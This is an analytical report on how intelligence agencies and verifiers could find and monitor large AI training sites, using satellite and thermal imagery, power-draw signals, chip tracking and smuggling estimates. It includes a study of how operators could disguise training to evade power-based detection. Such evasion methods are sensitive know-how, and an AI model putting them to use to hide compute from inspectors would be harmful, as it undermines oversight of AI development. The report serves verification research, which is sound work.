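The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined only two sites, but in more detail. They were the Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates, which the company Khazna was building, and xAI's Colossus in Memphis. The federation is a Washington research group that has long studied nuclear sites from above. The study's analyst had also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the study is not an independent check on Epoch AI's methods.

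For the Ajman site, the analyst compared Khazna's announcements with images from Google Earth and from Sentinel-2, a European satellite whose images are free but have a resolution of only about 10 meters.

| Khazna's announcement | What the images show |
|---|---|
| October 15, 2024: ground broken | October 14, 2024: marked perimeter and disturbed ground |
| April 21, 2025: "steel structures" complete | April 3, 2025: foundations still unfinished |
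| October 2024: in operation by the third quarter of 2025 | August 22, 2025: steel frame only nearing completion |
| April 2025: first phase complete in December 2026 | November 13, 2025: roof well advanced |

The first announcement was accurate, and the analyst considers the last one realistic. The two in between were far too optimistic, although Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". Ajman is a useful test because an outside observer with no access to the site caught a false claim, mostly with free pictures.

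The images were much less informative before Khazna announced the project. In May 2024, five months before the announcement, they showed two fenced yards with vehicles, materials and temporary storage units. An observer would have known that someone was preparing to build, but nothing in the images identified a data center.

Colossus would have been even harder to detect early. xAI put it in a former Electrolux appliance factory, so a search for cleared land and new roofs would have missed it. Visible signs appeared later, when xAI added power and cooling equipment outside.

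The analyst used that equipment to estimate power. The local utility had published an annotated image that labeled one planned substation as 150 MW. When a third substation of about the same size later appeared on the other side of the site, the analyst inferred another 150 MW. The utility's announcement of a second 150 MW supply supported this. The inference was reasonable, but it depended on the utility's label for a similar substation. Epoch AI's cooling method, which needs no such label, gave a range of about 200 to 500 MW for the site, according to the Federation of American Scientists, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

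Aerial images also showed that the site had 35 gas turbines by April 2025, when xAI had permission for 15, according to the study. Critics of the project had hired the airplane that took the pictures, but a good satellite image could have shown the turbines too. After public complaints, xAI removed some of the turbines, and a satellite image in October showed 12.

According to the study, images of a hall's foundations taken before the roof goes on may show where the rows of server racks will stand. An analyst could use the number of rows to estimate capacity, even if the owner later hid the cooling equipment. But this requires a suitable image from the few months when the floor was exposed.

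AI policy researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power, because they seldom show the number of chips, their type or the power they draw. The federation's analyst agreed that images can't show the chips, but defended their use for following construction and roughly estimating capacity. The evidence from Omaha supports both views, because the cooling model estimated cooling capacity almost exactly, but most of the estimated growth in computing power comes from assumptions about chips that the images don't show.

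### Finding an unknown site by computer

All these analysts knew roughly where to look. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that anyone can reliably find large data centers without that knowledge, since their buildings may be too generic. An experiment by Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, suggests otherwise. His program classifies satellite images by whether they show a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every site above 10 MW in his 2025 sample and missed four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW).

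Clymer's results are encouraging but only weak evidence for the common claim that satellites can find any data center above 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many large sites he tested. If there were 30, a program that misses one large data center in ten would still have about a 4 percent chance of finding them all. The four sites he missed were the only ones below 10 MW in his sample. He tested none between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might start to fail anywhere in that range.

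The studies also don't give a rate of false alarms, which is at least as important in a search. Suppose a country has 100,000 large industrial buildings and 100 of them are data centers above 10 MW. A program that finds all 100 but wrongly flags 2 percent of the others would produce about 2,000 false alarms, or 20 for every real site. NGA could probably check such a list using better images and other intelligence, but a small research group would struggle because a recent high-resolution image costs hundreds to thousands of dollars.

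Koopmanschap and Barten offer a physical explanation for Clymer's results. A 10 MW data center can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, and data centers of that size often use cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious.

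The owner of a 1 MW data center would more likely use air-cooled chillers, which hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also have. A 100 kW data center fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

The explanation is plausible, but cooling towers are a less dependable sign than it suggests. Abilene uses air-cooled chillers at a far larger scale. An analyst studying images of the site would notice the number of chillers rather than any single one, which could belong to a hospital. Koopmanschap and Barten themselves warn that the 10 MW figure rests on a single analysis and on the assumption that nobody has tried to conceal the site.

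A full search would also have to cover a large area. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At that price, imaging all of China once would cost about $144 million. Searchers could save most of this by first using free Sentinel-2 images to find new clearings and large roofs, then buying detailed images of only those sites. The first stage might miss a data center in an old factory, like Colossus.

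### Heat as a sign that a site is running

Optical images are a poor way to tell whether a finished data center is in use. Cars in the parking lot show that people are there, but those people may be builders or security guards. Thermal images could help, and they have recently become sharper. SatVu, a British company, launched its second thermal satellite, HotSat-2, on March 30, 2026. The Federation of American Scientists gives its resolution as up to 3.5 meters, which is unusually fine for a commercial thermal sensor.

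SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims the company can tell investors when a data center starts operating, because the site's chillers, substations and cooling plant give off heat. SatVu sells this service, so its claim is not independent evidence. The federation thinks useful heat signatures would probably be visible at a resolution of 3.5 meters, but leaves the subject to future research. A convincing test would compare SatVu's dates for a few dozen sites with the owners' records of when the servers started.

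At HotSat-2's resolution, the roof of a hall 100 meters wide and 200 meters long would cover about 1,600 pixels, so an analyst could see whether one end was warmer than the other. A typical large air-cooled chiller, perhaps 12 meters long and 2.5 meters wide, would be three or four pixels long but less than one pixel wide, so it would blur into its neighbors. HotSat-2 should therefore be able to show that a row of chillers is warm, but probably not which chillers in the row are on.

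A warm row of cooling equipment does not necessarily mean that servers are running. Before a data center opens, engineers often test the cooling with electric heaters that give off as much heat as the future servers, so the equipment may run for days before anyone installs a chip. Warmth is also hard to convert into megawatts, because an evaporative cooling tower removes much of its heat as water vapor, and its surfaces may be only slightly warmer than the air around them.

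*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for a temperature that stays nearly constant all day, because the chips and their cooling run constantly. That would take several images a day. Many factories and cold-storage warehouses also run around the clock, so the method works better on a site that analysts already know is a data center.

The best public example of thermal imaging at an AI site came from an airplane. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the gas turbines at Colossus, published thermal images in which 33 of the 35 turbines were hot. Memphis's mayor had said that only 15 were in use. The images clearly showed whether the turbines were running, but turbine exhaust is hundreds of degrees hotter than the air. A chiller is a much fainter target, especially for a satellite a few hundred kilometers up.

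### What classified sensors could add

The NRO's satellites should improve on these studies most in finding sites. Commercial images are already good enough to confirm that a large data center in the open exists once someone knows where to look. The NRO can use its own satellites to photograph places that no newspaper has mentioned, without paying a vendor for each picture. Its radar can also follow construction through cloud, which the Federation of American Scientists names as a serious obstacle for optical images.

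Sharper images would improve estimates of a data center's size, up to a point. The small fans on air-cooled chillers are generally distinct only in images sharper than 30 cm. Outsiders infer that the NRO's best optical satellites have a resolution of 10 cm. At that resolution, analysts could easily count the fans and would be less likely to confuse condensers with cooling towers, the mistake made in Wisconsin. They still couldn't measure a fan's speed or the temperature of the water inside the pipes, so part of the uncertainty about cooling capacity would remain. A picture of workers unloading servers wouldn't identify the chips either, because 10 cm is too coarse to read a shipping label.

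A large NRO satellite could take thermal images at a resolution of about 1.5 meters at best, if it carries a suitable sensor. That would give roughly five times as many pixels per roof as HotSat-2. Analysts could tell more reliably which halls were running, and perhaps which chillers, but a single image still wouldn't distinguish training from inference.

Sharper satellite images would reveal almost nothing more about who is using a data center or how capable the model is. At Omaha, they would only refine a power estimate that is already usable. An intercepted purchase order that named the chips would show whether a 79 MW building there held 40,000 H100-equivalents or 400,000.

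## Experiments on recognizing training from a site's power use

A data hall looks the same from above whether its chips are training a model or answering users, but its power draw may differ. Researchers have begun to test whether they can tell the two apart from power measurements. So far they have mostly considered an inspector with a meter at a declared site, whereas an intelligence agency would usually have to measure from much farther away.

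### Why training has a rhythm

In a large training run, thousands of chips each process their own part of a batch of data, then exchange results before starting on the next batch. They draw a lot of power while they compute and less while they exchange results. Every chip has to wait for the slowest one, so they all pause at about the same time, and the whole site's power draw rises and falls with each batch.

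*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) uses published measurements of this cycle to study how it might affect power grids. The paper assumes that one cycle takes between two-thirds of a second and two seconds. Computing fills 55 to 80 percent of that time, and power drops by about 30 percent during the exchange. If a training run's chips drew 100 MW while computing, their draw would fall to about 70 MW and recover roughly once a second, for weeks.

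Inference doesn't have this shared rhythm. Servers process users' requests in groups, but the software keeps adding new requests and removing finished ones, so the amount of work changes from one step to the next. Power use may vary as much as in training, but not at any particular frequency.

### A detector tested on simulated sites

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, a preprint from October 2026, Kimpson, Baker and Graham described a program that searches a power meter's readings for the rhythm of training. Companies do not publish power measurements from large AI sites, so the researchers tested the program on simulated readings. They took Ko and Zhu's model of training and added a slow drift in the rhythm, because overheating chips or congested network links can slow a real run for seconds or hours. Ko and Zhu had not modeled inference, so the researchers built their own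 model of it.

Each simulated site had one large job that used 90 percent of peak computing power. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs, which adapt an existing model to a narrower task, shared the rest. The large job was either training or inference, and the program had to tell which from five minutes of readings, taken 20 times a second.

The program first cuts the five minutes into 36 overlapping slices of 16 seconds. For each slice, it calculates how strongly the power swings at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, and compares each result with the median for that slice. It then looks for the strongest continuous path through the slices. The path may move to a neighboring frequency from one slice to the next, but each step costs a point:

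score = (sum of strengths along the path − number of frequency steps) / number of slices

Strength here is the natural logarithm of a frequency's power relative to the median. A training run gets a high score even if it gradually speeds up or slows down, because the path can follow it. Inference gets a low score because no frequency stays strong for long. The technique comes from passive sonar and searches for gravitational waves.

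The researchers set the alarm threshold so that 1 percent of the inference cases would trigger it. At that setting, the program detected all 200 simulated training runs at each level of drift up to 0.4 cycles per second, and 96 percent at the highest level they tried. A simpler test for one fixed frequency detected 98 percent of the runs when there was no drift, but only 23 percent at a drift of 0.4 cycles per second.

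With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent for each five-minute period, a site with no large training run would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the results from a whole day into one decision. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this method raised three false alarms.

The study made little use of real hardware, but the researchers did use a single Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, to measure how much extra computation an operator would need to disguise a training run. With the most effective disguise they found, 13 percent of simulated day-long runs escaped detection, but training a small model equally well took 93 percent more computation.

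False alarms from other kinds of work are a more serious problem for the detector. The experiments included five simulated loads that were not training but had a similar rhythm, such as inference requests that arrived in regular waves and a controller that kept switching a chip's power up and down. Three more elaborate classifiers labeled each load as training in at least 97 percent of cases. One of the five carried out every step of training and then threw the result away, which no meter could distinguish from real training because the electricity use is identical.

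The 1 percent false-alarm rate therefore applies only to sites whose ordinary work resembles the simulated inference, and nobody has compared that simulation with measurements from a real facility. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an inspector could set the threshold using the site's own readings from a period known to be free of training, but an agency watching a foreign site would have trouble finding such a period.

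The experimental evidence is better for readings taken inside the machines. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip. They recorded nine of the chips' built-in readings, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second. Their program separated training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. But the method requires access to the chips and some assurance that the operator can't falsify the readings. The NSA might obtain such readings by breaking into a site's network, though an intruder with that much access could probably read the names of the jobs instead.

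### Rhythms that engineers have recorded on real grids

Power engineers have already detected regular swings in data centers' power use from outside the sites. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) reviews their published measurements. At Dominion, a utility in Virginia, recordings showed power swings at a frequency of roughly 0.40 cycles per second. Engineers first mistook the swings for a stability problem in the grid, but about a year of recordings showed that they came from computers' changing workload.

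The Dominion case is good evidence that such a rhythm can reach the grid, but it does little to show that anyone can recognize training there, because Cheerla does not report what the computers were doing. The rhythm's frequency fits Ko and Zhu's range for fine-tuning, 0.3 to 0.7 cycles per second, but is slightly below their range for large training runs. It also matches a swing of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second that Kimpson and colleagues measured on an A100, caused by the chip's own power management. Such swings should partly cancel out across thousands of chips, since nothing synchronizes them, but the match makes it risky to identify a workload from its frequency.

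An analyst could mistake an electrical problem for training. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) describes a data center in the American Midwest whose power draw changed once a second in 2023, repeatedly setting off an oscillation in the grid at 11 cycles per second. Once a second is in the middle of the range expected for training, but the cause was an unintended cycle in the site's power electronics.

Other oscillations are easier to rule out as signs of training. In June 2022, the Dominion grid oscillated at about 14.7 cycles per second for around two hours, roughly ten times too fast for a training cycle. The data center's owner confirmed that its backup power units caused the oscillation.

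Ko and Zhu simulated connecting much more AI training to simplified models of the grids in western and northeastern North America. They found that training could cause oscillations over a wide area, especially when individual sites were large. An agency might then be able to detect a rhythm far from its source. But the grid amplifies some frequencies more than others, so a distant recording would reflect the grid's properties as well as the site's.

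Grid companies also have good reason to suppress these swings. Southern Company, a large American utility, limits a site's power swings to 10 MW at any frequency between 0.1 and 5 cycles per second. A gigawatt site training a single model would probably exceed that limit unless its owner smoothed the load. As more utilities adopt such limits, the pattern may become harder to find on the grid, even when a site's owner isn't trying to hide it.

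### What remains at a distance

The detector needs frequent power readings. Kimpson and colleagues found that it worked with two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Meters that filter out fast changes before recording them would need about 3.4 readings a second. When each reading covered a full second, detection fell to 32 percent, because high and low power within the same cycle largely canceled out.

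For a regular swing, the loss follows from a simple formula, where f is the number of cycles per second and T is the averaging time in seconds:

share of the swing that remains = |sin(π × f × T)| / (π × f × T)

The table applies it to a 30 MW swing that repeats 0.9 times a second, about what a 100 MW training run might produce.

| Averaging time | Swing left in the readings |
|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 30 MW |
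| 0.5 seconds | 21 MW |
| 1 second | 3 MW |
| 1 minute | At most 0.2 MW |
| 15 minutes | At most 0.01 MW |
| 1 hour | At most 0.003 MW |

Ordinary electricity meters often store one value every 15 minutes or every hour. An agency that copied a power company's billing data would therefore learn nothing about the rhythm of training, though the data might help it find unknown sites.

Some grid operators keep much faster records. The instruments that Dominion used, called synchrophasors, typically report 30 or 60 times a second. If the NSA copied such data from a foreign grid operator, it might be able to search for the rhythm of a training run. The instrument would have to be close to the data center, because one that covers a whole city mixes the site's power use with that of trains, factories and other data centers. Someone could also hide a sensor near the site's power line, but that would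 require an agent on the ground, not just the NRO's satellites or ordinary interception.

Anyone can also measure a grid's frequency at any outlet connected to it, even hundreds of kilometers from the data center. When demand falls suddenly, generators speed up slightly and the frequency rises. On July 22, 2026, data centers in Virginia switched about 3,800 MW to backup power after a fault, and the frequency rose to 60.092 Hz, compared with a nominal 60. In proportion, a 30 MW swing would change the frequency by less than 0.001 Hz, and probably by less still, since the swing reverses within a second. Normal variations in demand change it by far more than that.

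The same change in power shifts the frequency of a smaller grid more. In May 2025, a loss of 387 MW of demand in Dublin raised the frequency of Ireland's grid by about 0.32 Hz, according to *From Grid to Chip*. In proportion, a 30 MW change would shift it by about 0.025 Hz. Measurements at an outlet might therefore reveal a large training run on an island, but probably not one on a continental grid like China's. Even a clear signal would not show which site had caused it.

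Satellites are too slow to detect the one-second rhythm in power use. Heat passes through metal, water and air before it leaves the building, which smooths out rapid changes before a thermal camera could record them.

A series of thermal images could at best show that a site's heat output stays level for days, which would be a hint of training. But inference can also produce level output, because an operator may use quiet hours at night for bulk work such as processing documents, and a service with customers around the world may have no quiet hours. None of these studies tested whether the pattern over days can reliably identify training.

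### Estimating computation from energy

Averaging removes the rhythm but leaves the total energy intact. An agency that learned a site's average power over three months, from billing records for example, could therefore try to calculate how much computation took place there. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, examined how far such a calculation can go. It starts from a simple relation:

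total energy = energy per operation × number of operations + overhead

A meter measures only total energy use. In the researchers' tests on A100 chips, the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the number format. Even for 16-bit numbers alone, which developers commonly use for training, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, depending largely on the data. A hundred joules could therefore power between 46 and 91 trillion 16-bit operations.

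The researchers used these measurements to calculate how much undeclared computation an operator could hide from an inspector who knew the site's power use and had confirmed the declared job. The upper limit was 116 percent of the chip's capacity. The limit can exceed 100 percent because the chip processes some number formats faster than the declared one. In a test on a real chip, the researchers hid 41 percent.

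The limit fell to 5.9 percent for an inspector who could rerun the declared work on similar hardware, knew the chips' clock speed, and made assumptions about the kind of work that might be hidden. That figure is weak evidence of what an intelligence agency could do, because an agency has no declaration to check and can't rerun a foreign developer's job. The measurements also come from the built-in energy counter of one type of chip. A meter outside the building would include the power used by cooling and other equipment, which adds to the uncertainty.

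A rough estimate is still possible. An H100 that runs at 40 percent of its rated speed and draws 1 kW, including its share of the server, uses 2.5 picojoules per operation. If a site's computers used 100 MW for 90 days, the total would be:

100 million watts × 7.8 million seconds / 2.5 picojoules = about 3 × 10^26 FLOP

Chips twice as efficient would double the result. An agency could use this figure to judge whether the site had enough energy for a frontier training run. But inference uses energy too, so the total does not show whether a run took place. It also does not show whether the operator divided the computation among several models.

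### What a power signal can't show

Even a perfect recording of power use at the site would not identify the model or its developer. The rhythm depends on the model's size, the amount of data in each batch, the type of chip and the network between the chips, and many combinations of these produce the same rhythm, such as 0.9 cycles per second.

A power signal reveals even less about how good the model is. Chips use about the same amount of electricity whether the text they process is carefully selected or badly filtered. The power cycle can also continue normally after a software bug has stopped the model from improving.

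## Estimates of how large a hidden site could be

A power meter is useful only if the data center's location is already known, and a state training a model in secret would try to hide the whole site. No public document gives the size of the largest site that the NRO and the NSA could miss. The available estimates come from outside researchers, who have mostly tried to work out either how small a data center must be for satellites to overlook it or how many AI chips are unaccounted for.

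### Detection limits by size

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centers stay mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 10 MW, if their owners make no effort to hide them. Below that size, detection quickly gets harder. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

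The reasoning is based on cooling towers, which make a small 10 MW building conspicuous. These towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW, and smaller sites can use more common equipment. In the United States, central chillers serve 19 percent of commercial floor space, while packaged air conditioners, which would suit a 0.1 MW site, serve 58 percent.

Analysts who have a power company's records face a similar problem, because many other customers also draw steady power day and night.

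| Capacity (H100-equivalents) | Power | Known data centers above this power, worldwide | Other customers with a similar steady load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | No separate estimate | Hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | Millions of businesses in the United States alone |

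Even a very large electricity load is weak evidence that a site is training AI, because cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 American mines with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW. An owner who generates electricity on site may not appear in the power company's records.

An underground site would be hidden from cameras, but its compressors and fans might still shake the ground. Seismic sensors can pick up this vibration, but they have to be near the site, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. The operator could also dampen the vibration.

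The 10,000 figure rests on one study, the test of Clymer's image classifier. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this test shows sites of that size can be detected, but doesn't show that smaller ones would escape detection. An intelligence agency with better sensors might find them. The range for concealed sites has even less evidence behind it, because nobody has tested a search against an owner who was trying to hide a site. That range is an informed judgment, and the true limit could lie well outside it.

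The limit also depends more on power than on computing capacity, because a site that produces more heat needs more cooling equipment. Epoch AI projects that a Google building due to open in Omaha in January 2028 will use 0.26 kW per H100-equivalent. A 10 MW site with equally efficient chips would hold about 38,000 H100-equivalents, nearly four times as many as the rule of thumb suggests. Even if satellites remained as good at finding 10 MW sites as they are now, they could miss much more computing capacity. A state that depended on smuggled or older chips would gain less from this efficiency.

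### What a hidden site could train

A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents running at 35 percent of their rated speed would perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. That is slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026) cites that estimate and a later one for GPT-5. The table shows how long a hidden site would need to match each estimate, and adds two larger amounts for comparison.

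| Amount of computation | FLOP | Time with 10,000 H100-equivalents | Time with 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 69 days | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 6.6 × 10^25 | 7 months | 22 days |
| Near the largest published estimates for any model | 5 × 10^26 | 4.5 years | 5.5 months |
| All of Colossus 2 for 90 days | 3 × 10^27 | 27 years | 2.7 years |

A site at the lower end of the range could therefore repeat a frontier training run from a few years ago, but it would be far behind the largest open sites. A site at the upper end would need less than six months to match almost any run with a published estimate.

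The comparison with GPT-4 understates what a hidden developer could achieve today, because methods have improved. GPT-5 is much more capable than GPT-4, yet by these estimates it took only about three times as much computation. Rahman uses a published estimate that the efficiency of the main stage of training triples every year. At that rate, after three years a hidden developer who knew the new methods could get the same result with one twenty-seventh of the computation.

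In another respect, the calculation underestimates how long a site would need. It assumes every chip works on one successful run, but developers also need chips for experiments, failed attempts and using the finished model. A site that spent half its time on other work would take twice as long to finish the run.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

The other approach starts from chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China in general and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers.

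These "chips" are probably H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's analysts have elsewhere described 660,000 H100-equivalents as roughly 3 percent of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 22 million. A weaker chip counts as a fraction of an H100-equivalent, so the number of physical chips would be different.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could also trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is very loose for a single site, because one owner would have to collect all the missing chips and put them in a building that drew about a gigawatt, which would be extremely hard to hide.

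The bound may also be too low because analysts can trace chips to an owner without knowing where the chips are, and the owner could move some of them to a secret site. Press investigations into Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, show how this might look. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. Reporters suspect that some of the missing 50,000 went to China, but nobody has proved it.

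The Megaspeed case also shows why purchase records may reveal more than satellite images. Import records and an inventory showed, to within a few thousand, how many chips were missing. A satellite could have photographed all of the company's data centers without showing that any were missing.

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, and only three companies make the fast memory the chips need. Cooling units and transformers are available from many more suppliers, and buyers have innocent reasons to order them. A very large chip order attracts attention by itself. One broker told reporters that Nvidia had sent staff to inspect the installation after a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company.

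The paperwork for a purchase can also reveal where the building is. If the NSA reads that a freight company delivered 1,000 servers to an industrial park, NGA can examine that park instead of a whole province.

This works less well for chips that China makes itself, because they don't appear in Nvidia's sales records or pass through a foreign port. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, measured in computing capacity. But if even a tenth of Huawei's output went to a secret project, American officials would need a source inside China to learn of it, such as the access to Huawei's servers that the NSA had more than 15 years ago.

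### Chips smuggled into China

Smugglers have already moved large numbers of AI chips without the American government stopping them. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 China had received smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's total AI computing capacity.

The analysts made two estimates and combined them. For the first, they used indictments and press reports to add up the chips in twelve cases where chips had left legal supply chains. The total was about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases, Megaspeed and the American server maker Supermicro, made up almost 90 percent of it. Prosecutors accused several Supermicro employees of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed them on to China.

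The analysts reduced the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then increased it to allow for unnoticed smuggling. They assumed that investigators had probably found about a quarter of the diverted chips, but that the share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. This gave a central estimate of 530,000.

The second estimate was based on the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Reporters had found dozens of sellers. The analysts multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which they put at between 204 and 12,000. After allowing for buyers who arranged their own imports, they estimated a total of 700,000 chips.

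The share of smuggling that investigators detect is the weakest part of the calculation. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and says the evidence isn't enough to tell whether the true share is closer to 10 or 80 percent. If investigators had detected 80 percent, the total would be only a little larger than the amount in the public cases.

Other groups have reached similar numbers. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. But the ChinaTalk analyst started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its market calculation from CNAS, so an error in the CNAS method could affect all three estimates.

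Customs statistics are a more independent source. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Trade figures from two countries often disagree for harmless reasons, such as goods that only pass through a port, so the gap is only a lead. An intelligence agency could follow it up by looking for the companies that filed the import declarations.

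All of this comes from public material. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible estimate of its own. The NSA could improve on the public figures by reading brokers' messages, but nobody outside the government knows whether it has done so.

A Chinese company may put smuggled chips in an ordinary data center that anyone can photograph, since the risk lies mainly in buying them. Smuggled chips also tend to be sold in small lots. One seller told reporters that companies usually ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. To fill a secret site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, the Chinese government would have to gather about 15 percent of the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's central estimate, or use chips it had acquired legally.

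### The estimate behind *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to estimate how many chips a government could hide before an AI agreement took effect. The estimate appears in *AI 2040*, the group's scenario in which the United States and China regulate AI together. The group calls the scenario's strategy Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

In the scenario, each government expects the other to cheat. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them to data centers that both sides can inspect. A government that wanted a secret project would therefore have to remove its chips from the records beforehand.

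A reader quoted the group's main result in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*. The forecasters assume that the Chinese government competently diverts chips, starting a year before the agreement, and that the American government competently carries out the plan's policies. They estimate that China could then obtain 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity (80 percent confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which does not account for the chance that someone discovers the project later.

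That is 15 times the upper end of Koopmanschap and Barten's range, but the two estimates are closer as shares of the world's compute. The scenario assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so 1.5 million would be less than 1 percent. In a world with 22 million, 100,000 is about 0.5 percent. The forecasters were also estimating the size of a whole project, which could use many buildings. At 0.26 kW per H100-equivalent, 1.5 million would draw about 390 MW, as much as 39 sites of 10 MW each.

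"Unambiguous evidence" is a demanding standard. The NSA might intercept several suspicious orders, and NGA might find a building with unusual cooling, yet American officials could lack proof that would convince an ally. The estimate therefore includes projects that the agencies strongly suspected. The share of chips that China could divert without raising any suspicion would presumably be smaller.

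Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose writer contributed to the scenario, gives a similar figure. It reports that the forecasters expect to locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most are in data centers too large to hide, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to much of the rest. The forecasters calculate that a secret project with the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, and they think someone would very likely discover a project of about 500,000 H100-equivalents in that time.

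These numbers depend on chip companies opening their records to both governments and on inspectors visiting data centers. Neither is happening now, so the numbers don't describe what the agencies can do today. The forecasters had different intuitions about secret projects while writing the scenario and still describe their uncertainty as substantial.

### What the verification proposals rely on

Researchers who design AI agreements have had to decide how much to rely on satellites for this work. The 2024 paper by Wasil and colleagues, which favored infrared sensing for concealed sites, was an early attempt. Scher and Thiergart, Baker and colleagues, and Harack and colleagues each published a longer study in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten recorded which methods each study includes.

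| Method | Wasil and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft or drones | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Power consumption | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Signals intelligence or cyber operations | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Financial intelligence | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Human intelligence and interviews | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
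| Whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Register of chip locations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four studies include satellites, but none relies on them alone. Only two include the kind of work the NSA does. The three later studies add human intelligence or interviews, which Wasil and colleagues left out. A "yes" means only that a study includes a method, not how much its authors trust it.

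Koopmanschap and Barten expect little from signals intelligence, because training traffic stays inside the building and an operator can disguise or cut off the rest. This is a good reason to doubt that the NSA could find a site from its traffic alone, but the NSA can also look for the messages and invoices of people who build and supply the site. The paper covers some of those traces under sales records and human sources, but it doesn't estimate how large a site could be and still stay hidden from signals intelligence.

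The usefulness of satellites also depends on what an agreement forbids. The strictest proposal in the comparison, a 2025 draft treaty by Scher and other colleagues, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Running at 35 percent of their rated speed, 1,000 H100-equivalents would reach that limit in 33 days, at a site of about 1 MW that satellites might well miss. Two other proposals set the limit at 10^27 FLOP. At the same speed, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need nine years to reach it, and one with 100,000 would need 11 months. Satellites could therefore contribute a lot to enforcing the looser limit but rather little to enforcing the stricter one.

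Chip tracking would make the search easier. If an agreement let inspectors follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data center, the agencies would only have to find chips that owners had hidden before it began. Without such an agreement, new chips keep arriving, and the agencies have to keep searching.

### Training spread over many sites

All these size limits assume that the chips for a training run are in one place. Developers prefer this because the chips need very fast connections to exchange results after every batch. Newer methods reduce this exchange by having each site train its own copy of the model on several batches before sending the other sites a compressed record of the changes. The sites then average the changes and continue training.

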